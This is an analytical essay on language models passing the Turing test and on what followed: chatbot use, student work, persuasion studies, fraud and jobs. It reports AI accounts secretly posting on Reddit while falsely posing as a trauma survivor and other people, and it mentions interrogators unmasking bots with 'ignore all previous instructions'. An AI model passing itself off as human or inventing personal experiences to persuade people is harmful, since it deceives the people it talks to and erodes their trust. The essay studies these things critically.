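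Turing was too optimistic about the date and the hardware. He thought a computer would need to store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta that did well in recent tests, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at one byte each, they take up more than 3,000 times as much space as he allowed.

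Turing's other forecast, that talk of machines thinking would go unchallenged, is harder to score. Many people now say that a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for its answer, but the claim that it really thinks is still disputed. Turing would not have joined that dispute, since he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

### What others expected, and the bet

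*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) quotes the writer Brian Christian, who once played the human in a Turing test competition. He expected the first year in which computers passed to be "a historic, epochal one", but he looked forward more to the following year, when people would have to learn how to be recognisably human again.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He also expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). If he was right, there would be no single day for the public to react to, which could partly explain the muted response that OpenAI attributes to the inertia of daily life.

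In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Turing had left many details open, so they needed their own rules, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out. Three judges each question a computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The people and the computer may invent life stories.

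To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The ranking condition is demanding, because a computer that every judge took for a human would still fail if the judges found two of the people slightly more convincing.

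*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025 the question was still open, and 525 forecasters together gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass on these terms before 2030. On a related question about a long test with informed and adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029. Jones and Bergen had released their first results seven months earlier, so these forecasters evidently thought that no AI had yet passed the harder versions of the test.

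### Early contests and Eugene Goostman

In 1990 Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which judges exchanged messages with a program and a person at the same time. The most human-like program won a prize whether or not it had fooled many people, so winning did not mean passing the Turing test. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the competition a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field.

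The best-known early claim came from a University of Reading contest on 7 June 2014, where a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. Its programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive bad grammar and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The Daily Dot took 30 per cent as the pass mark and asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from the result, tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted a transcript of their conversation.

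Later evidence shows that 30 per cent is a low mark. When Jones and Bergen tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, it won 20 of its 73 games against online participants, two wins short of passing 30 per cent.

### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen released their first results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human another interrogator had to identify.

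The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the human, rate their confidence and explain the choice. The software delayed the machines' replies based on message length so that instant answers could not give them away. The 1,023 games analysed lasted a median of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes.

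Two of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it details of the game and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine over the real person.

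| Machine | Students | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in almost three games out of four, and LLaMa-3.1 did about as well as the people it played against. Without the persona, both models did clearly worse than the humans when students asked the questions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did no better than a program written almost sixty years earlier.

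Students were harder to fool, perhaps because they shared a campus with the other human player and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. But most of them still mistook GPT-4.5 for their fellow student when it used its persona.

Critics can most easily object to the persona prompt, because a person wrote it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Both points are fair. Jones and Bergen had also tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and chosen the combinations that worked best, but they then tested those combinations in new games, so the 73 per cent is not just a lucky result picked from many. The prompt still limits what the result shows about the machine. GPT-4.5 could play a convincing young person once someone had worked out that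 this was the part to play. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

### Could the interrogators tell at all?

Most experiments look for a difference, but a machine passes a three-party Turing test if interrogators fail to find one between it and a human. They might fail because they are bored or careless. If they all guessed at random, every machine would score about 50 per cent and appear to pass. Statisticians call this the problem of confirming a null result.

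Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were only guessing. If they were, ELIZA should have won about half its games, but it won 23 per cent. This suggests that the interrogators could recognise a machine when it was crude enough, but it is weaker evidence that they could detect subtler differences.

ELIZA's score also suggests that participants may often have guessed. If everyone who paid attention spotted ELIZA and everyone else guessed, choosing it half the time, 46 per cent of the games would have to be guesses to produce its score of 23 per cent. The true share is probably lower, since some participants chose ELIZA because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

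Guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's result, however, because it pulls every score towards 50 per cent and so would have made the model look less convincing than it was. If 46 per cent of GPT-4.5's games had also been guesses, the interrogators who were paying attention would have had to choose it as the human more than 90 per cent of the time.

One could also argue that, with a score of 73 per cent, GPT-4.5 failed a test of being indistinguishable from people. Interrogators who choose the machine that often are picking up on some difference between it and the person, even if they draw the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also vary in how human they seem in a chat window, so some would regularly beat others. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old too.

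### More time

Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with games of 15 minutes instead of five. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games and could not end them early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

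Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant. The success rate fell from 73 to 59 per cent, but this can't be attributed to the extra ten minutes alone because the model had also changed. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA allow a better comparison because both experiments included them. Against online participants, LLaMa-3.1 fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA from 27 to 17 per cent. Either drop could be chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if more time helps interrogators. Jones and Bergen suggest trying an hour or several hours, which would be closer to the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet.

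### The games without a time limit

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, whose revised paper appeared in August 2026, followed Turing's text more literally and got a very different result. They set no time limit and ran 37 games in which OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo imitated a human. They also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, to provide the human benchmark that Turing's question requires. Only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human.

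The sample is small but large enough to rule out a true win rate of 50 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo probably failed because it is an older model, dating from 2023. Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's failure is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

Age can't be the whole explanation. ELIZA won 23 per cent of its five-minute games, whereas GPT-4-Turbo won less than 3 per cent of its untimed ones, and nobody believes that ELIZA is better at conversation. Either the interrogators in the untimed games were much harder to fool, or something about GPT-4-Turbo's replies gave it away quickly. Instructions can also make a big difference. In an earlier study by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, people took GPT-4o for a human 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona and they spoke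 to only one partner. The same model managed 21 per cent when it had no persona and people also spoke to a real person.

The games in which a man imitates a woman follow Turing's wording but matter little to this result. A machine that fools one interrogator in 37 would fail by almost any benchmark, unless interrogators nearly always caught the men too. The benchmark would matter for a machine that won 35 or 40 per cent of its games, because it would fail if the mark were 50 per cent but could pass Turing's own test if the men fooled interrogators no more often than it did.

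Temtsin and colleagues are therefore right that passing a five-minute game does not show that a model would pass Turing's game, which has no time limit. But they did not test the models that passed, so their result cannot overturn the San Diego result. An untimed game with a newer model and a persona prompt would be a much better test.

### What the interrogators were judging

Turing imagined that interrogators would ask the machine for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, or set it a chess problem or a sum. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12 per cent of the time. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the other player's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent of games.

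Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Some said they could "just tell". Asking about human experiences such as love was one of the least effective strategies, perhaps because models learn from a vast amount of writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, though it is unclear whether these tricks helped or skilful interrogators happened to use them.

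Interrogators who judged a player to be human because he or she did not know something were right more often than most. Turing may have foreseen this. In his sample dialogue, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Modern machines have to hide how much they know to seem human, whereas the difficulty in 1950 was making them clever enough.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human. That idea can change as people get used to chatbots and perhaps learn to recognise them, so an unchanged machine could pass this year and fail in five years. Very few other AI milestones work like this. For example, a chess program that could beat the world champion in 1997 could still beat the same player today.

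Passing the Turing test shows that a machine can replace a person in a short written conversation without the other party noticing. This matters for online deception and for jobs that consist of such conversations.

### Newer models and expert judges

Research with newer models has mostly moved on to other versions of the game. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), 1,920 people each judged whether one written answer came from a human or GPT-5, and GPT-5 also acted as a judge. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) tests whether nine AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, can imitate one another. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts several people and several AI systems into the same test.

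These designs can be useful for finding out, for example, whether software could detect machines that people miss. But a test based on finished text is easier for the machine to pass in one important respect, because the judge cannot follow up a suspicious answer. Tests between AI systems leave out the human interrogator, whose beliefs about people and machines are a large part of what the original game measures.

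Expert interrogators would be a harder test for the models. Jones and Bergen did not recruit any, though they asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy. This is some evidence that ordinary familiarity doesn't help, but a person who uses a chatbot every day may never have tried to tell one from a human. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. Someone who had played two hundred games and learned the result of each might do far better than the participants in San Diego, who were not told their results between rounds.

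### When the crossing happened

Studying what changed after machines passed the Turing test requires choosing a date when they passed it. There are at least four candidates, and some people think no machine has passed yet.

| Date | Reason to choose it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT made fluent conversation with a machine common | It rests on impressions, not a controlled test |
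| 2024 | People took GPT-4 with a persona for a human 54% of the time | They spoke to one partner and had no real person to compare it with |
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 beat real people in the three-party test | The games lasted five minutes and the model needed a persona |
| May 2026 | PNAS published the results, including the 15-minute games | This is the date of an article, not of a new ability |
| Not yet | GPT-4-Turbo failed without a time limit, and no machine has met the terms of Kurzweil's bet | The untimed games used an older model |

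Late 2022 has the weakest support as the date when machines passed the Turing test, although it best fits many people's memories. In 2023, headlines in *Nature* and TechRadar announced that ChatGPT had broken or passed the test. But without suitable instructions, a language model fails simply because it admits to being an AI. The ChatGPT released in 2022 was not designed to pass for a person, so most users never had the surprise of discovering that a supposed human was a machine.

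The evidence for 2024 is better, but the test was easier because each interrogator had only one partner. The interrogator had to compare that partner with a mental picture of a human, and someone who calls everybody human will pass every machine. The three-party game prevents this, because exactly one of the two players is human.

March 2025 is the most defensible date for a machine passing the standard test, but machines probably had the ability earlier. Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, eight months before Jones and Bergen reported that it could match real people. With the right prompt, it could probably have done so as soon as it came out. News of the result also spread slowly. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) appeared in The Week in June 2026, more than a year after the preprint, and was filed under "Under the Radar".

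There are also good reasons to require a harder test. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page about Jones and Bergen thought nobody should say AI had passed until it passed under stricter conditions. This is reasonable for anyone who, like Kurzweil, wants the test to indicate human-level intelligence. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their stricter conditions in 2002, so they were not unfairly raising the standard just because a machine had met the old one.

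The premise that machines have passed is therefore sound if it refers to short conversations with ordinary people and a suitable prompt. OpenAI's remark about the "popular conception" of the test requires only that. But the crossing was gradual and disputed, which makes it hard to say what happened afterwards. The candidate dates run from late 2022 to May 2026, about three and a half years. Chatbots spread through offices and schools after the first of these dates but mostly before the last. Comparing the years before 2022 with the period since 2026 would avoid having to choose a date, but the comparison would include everything else that language models had done in between, from writing code to answering legal questions. It could not show how much of the change was due to machines passing for human.

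## What changed in daily life once machines could pass for human

Surveys, crime reports and experiments now make it possible to check OpenAI's claim that daily life carried on after machines passed the Turing test. The changes differ in whether anybody had to mistake a machine for a person. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe knows a machine is answering, but a student who hands in a chatbot's essay needs the marker to believe that a student wrote it.

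### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI says that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, or about one in seven people in the world if each user is a different person. These are the company's own counts, but independent surveys also show rapid growth. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. About a quarter used them every day. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026, although Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) notes that the wording of the question changed in the last year.

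Much of this use is mundane. Four in ten adults looked up information with a chatbot, and 38 per cent of those with jobs used one at work. But a fifth of all adults asked for medical advice, which is a large change of habit in under four years. Only 8 per cent consulted a chatbot about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

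People who never open a chatbot may still read AI-written text, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Six in ten Americans told Pew they read these summaries. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that people click on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with a summary and 15 per cent of those without one. The summaries may not cause the whole gap, since they may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading. Still, a website that depends on search traffic could lose a good part of its income while its former readers notice only that searching is a little quicker.

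### Companionship

One in ten American adults told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support, and 4 per cent, or roughly ten million people, used them for companionship. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 undergraduates in December 2025. Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students* reports that 15 per cent of them used AI for companionship, for advice or to cope with loneliness.

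Most users say chatbots have made no difference to their personal lives. Among American adults, 35 per cent, or about seven in ten of those who use chatbots, said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships, while 6 per cent thought they helped and 7 per cent thought they hurt.

Experiments on whether chatbots relieve loneliness have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. The relief was mostly short-term. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned each person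 a type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Averages like these can also miss rare but terrible outcomes. Several American families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers who had confided in a chatbot killed themselves. Users of companion apps generally know they are talking to a machine, so the apps did not need to pass the Turing test to become important to their users.

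### Student work

Universities changed quickly and noticeably. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports that 66 per cent of British undergraduates used AI in 2024 and almost all did by December 2025. Freeman's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (2025) reports that the share using it for assessed work rose from 53 to 88 per cent in a year, and HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) puts it at 94 per cent. These figures don't measure cheating. The most common uses in the 2025 survey were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas.

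About two thirds of the students in the 2026 survey said that their assessments had changed significantly in response to AI. Universities usually change slowly, and only 36 per cent of students felt that theirs encouraged them to use the technology. But universities had to change assessments because an essay written at home was no longer evidence of who had written it.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) tested how well markers could spot exam answers written by AI. They invented 33 psychology students at the University of Reading and submitted answers written by GPT-4 in their names. The markers failed to flag 94 per cent of the scripts and on average gave them higher marks than real students received. This was a kind of Turing test with qualified judges who did not know they were taking part. The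 exams were unsupervised, so the result is weak evidence about exams taken under supervision.

It is less clear how this affects students' learning. Times Higher Education's *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* (2026) reports little agreement among students on whether AI helps or hinders learning and well-being. In a case study of medical students described by The Decoder, those who relied on AI without human feedback performed worst and felt most confident. One case study can't settle the question, but it is a good reason not to rely on students' own opinions of how much they are learning.

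### Machine-written text

Readers, like the Reading examiners, struggle to recognise machine-written text, so researchers use statistics to estimate how much of it there is. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They used trends from before ChatGPT to predict how often each word would appear in 2024, then looked for words that appeared far more often than predicted. Many were stylistic words that chatbots favour, such as "delves". They estimated that language models helped to write at least 13.5 per cent of that year's biomedical abstracts.

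This is a minimum, because text without any of the telltale words isn't counted. The count also includes abstracts where researchers used a chatbot only to tidy up the English, which can greatly help people writing in a second language.

The change extends beyond science. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or heavily revised about 18 per cent of the text in consumer complaints to an American financial regulator, and about 24 per cent of that in corporate press releases. The complaints usually still came from annoyed customers, so an official who read them all day could easily have missed the change.

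### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, 2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared machines that pass for human to counterfeit money and argued that the law should punish those who make them or pass them on. A forged banknote harms more than the shopkeeper who accepts it, because shopkeepers who hear of forgeries start to distrust genuine notes. Dennett feared that counterfeit people would similarly destroy trust, and with it citizens' ability to govern themselves.

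His comparison also exposes a weakness in the claim that little changed. When a machine passes for human, the person it deceives does not notice. If we asked a hundred people whether a machine had ever fooled them in conversation, those who had never talked to such a machine would say no, and so would those it had fooled completely. We could learn almost nothing from their answers about how many belong to each group, so the lack of public notice is weak evidence that machines passing for human had no effect.

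If people didn't notice that machines were passing for human, that isn't evidence for or against an effect on their daily lives. People sometimes learn the truth later, when an operator confesses or money disappears from an account. A large effect should also show up in statistics, even if no individual victim can explain it.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, and later admitted it. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its author a "delta".

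*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the study, explains how the system worked. Software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received another language model's guesses at the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third version had been trained on past comments that won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, used a language model to choose the best, and usually waited about 15 minutes before posting it.

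| Author of the reply | Share of replies that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

These figures come from 478 of the original 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded the rest because they had been deleted. Profiling the people who wrote the posts, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made almost no difference to the results.

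The comparison is unfair to ordinary users. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to people and machines, and the human average includes hasty replies, whereas the AI sent only the best of 16 drafts. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots also falsely posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some people may have been persuaded by invented experiences rather than better arguments. But the generic version also did better than about 96 per cent of the forum's most successful debaters, so careless human replies cannot explain the whole difference.

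The study had serious ethical faults. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the members had not consented to the research. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content but still let through the invented trauma survivor. The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish, so no journal has reviewed the results. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before researchers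 study them.

The experiment had faults, but it is the clearest evidence that life can change without people noticing. According to The Decoder, the bots posted 1,783 comments over four months in a community whose members enjoy picking holes in arguments. The researchers say that no member raised the suspicion that AI wrote them. Many members were furious when they learned the truth. If the team had kept quiet, they might still remember those months as normal. The known effect was small, though, since the bots changed some people's minds about subjects such as teachers' pay.

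### Persuasion by machines and by experts

A much better experiment compares AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. In most of them, the partner tried to persuade the participant of a position on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with the change after a chat on an unrelated topic.

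Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching did not close the gap, even though the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

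The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, but participants found it more human-like. An AI used covertly would therefore have to give up much of its advantage to pass for human. It would still match a champion debater, and anyone could run thousands of copies at once.

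Opinions moved further in conversations with more checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were poor at telling when their partner had made something up.

To see whether AI could change behaviour as well as opinions, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. After talking to AI, people gave about 21 pence more than after an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, added about 7 pence.

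Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed many of the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave measurably more. One conversation with a persuasive machine is therefore unlikely to decide how someone votes a year later. Talking to a chatbot every week might have a more lasting influence, but the study did not test that. Its participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is more time than most voters would give a campaign's text messages.

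### Fraud and impersonation

Passing for human matters most directly in fraud, where many victims eventually learn that someone deceived them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) collects complaints about internet crime in the United States. In 2025, the first year the report counted AI separately, 22,364 of about a million complaints involved AI. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4 per cent.

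The true share could be much higher, because victims may have no way of knowing whether a person or a program wrote the messages. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low. Only $19 million of the $929 million lost to romance and similar confidence scams had a known link to AI, although these scams can consist of months of friendly typed conversation, which language models are good at.

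The figure could also be too high. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI total, and fraudsters often advertise fake AI trading programs. If the count includes complaints that mention AI for that reason, some of the victims believed a false claim about AI but never dealt with a convincing machine.

The overall trend doesn't settle the matter either, because losses were already rising fast before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

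| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Rise on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fastest in percentage terms before chatbots were widely available, but the largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows what would have happened without AI, and part of the rise may only reflect more victims coming forward, as an FBI agent acknowledges in WMAR's *You're on a hit list*. Most victims probably never report their losses. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, gives a different count of reported scam losses, $15.9 billion, alongside estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The total is so uncertain that AI could have added billions of dollars in losses without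 anyone being able to prove it.

The smaller categories better show what is new. Criminals stole more than $5 million by cloning the voices of family members and inventing emergencies, according to iTnews. That is a tiny part of all fraud, but parents can no longer be as sure that a familiar voice on the phone belongs to their child.

### Public opinion and the law

Daily life kept going, but many Americans are worried about AI. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected a positive one. Almost two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) shows that young adults are the most pessimistic, although they are also among the heaviest users, so the fear isn't confined to people who have never tried the technology. These are mostly expectations about the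 future, however, and a person can hold them while finding chatbots harmless so far.

Governments have started to respond to machines that seem human. A New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its regulator's December 2025 draft proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

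These laws are evidence that human-like machines have already had some effect, since governments seldom regulate a product that nobody uses. They do less about Dennett's problem of counterfeit people. A reminder that a chatbot is artificial may help a lonely teenager who has begun to treat it as a friend despite knowing what it is, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to pose as a widow's new admirer will not include that reminder. Even a well-meaning operator may ignore a disclosure rule, as the Zurich team did on Reddit. In 2019 California had already outlawed some undisclosed bots that try to sell something or influence a vote, so concern about counterfeit people is older than ChatGPT.

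### What stayed the same

Half of American adults still do not use chatbots. The best evidence that ordinary routines continued is the American Time Use Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks thousands of people what they did the previous day. Television remained by far the largest leisure activity, taking up about 2.8 hours of the average day in 2022 and 2.6 hours in 2024.

In the same survey, the share of employed people who did some work at home on the days they worked rose from 24 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent in 2022, after the pandemic. In 2024 it was 33 per cent. Covid visibly changed daily routines by moving millions of people out of their offices, while the first two years of ChatGPT had no comparable effect on where people worked.

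Several of the changes people blame on AI also have older causes. Students could buy essays online long before chatbots could write them, and romance scams are older still. Language models made these deceptions cheaper and available to more people. That can matter a great deal, but the spread of an existing deception is harder to date than the appearance of a new one.

OpenAI is therefore right that most people kept dividing their time in much the same way, at least until 2024. But the time-use figures cannot show whether the activities themselves changed. A student who wrote an essay alone in 2022 and one who wrote it with ChatGPT in 2024 would both have reported spending the evening on homework.

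## What jobs, firms and output show so far

The time-use figures measure hours worked, but not whether employers hired fewer people or workers produced more. Payroll records, business surveys and studies of programmers provide evidence on both. Few of the jobs in these studies depend on a machine passing for human, so the results are about language models in general rather than the Turing test.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

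The best-known sign that AI may be affecting jobs comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up.

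They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

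Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms reduced their number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them, and the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. Slower hiring is easy to miss because graduates who aren't hired get no redundancy notice and may never know that the job existed.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office work would match how people use a chatbot.

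Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for some of these differences.

| Differences taken into account | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to higher interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
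| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The final figure is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for the exposed occupations. Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but the reason is unclear. Graduates may have fared worse after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

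The sample is also unrepresentative, because it includes only firms that survived and kept using ADP, and too many of them are large. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, adds that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. The researchers present the 19 per cent as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

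### Remote work as a rival explanation

Working from home may explain part of the gap. Young employees need supervision and learn a lot from the people sitting near them, so a firm whose staff are rarely in the office has less reason to hire beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Researchers who look only at AI could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

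One study used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. It compared occupations well above average on measures of AI and remote work with those well below. Analysed separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When the study included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

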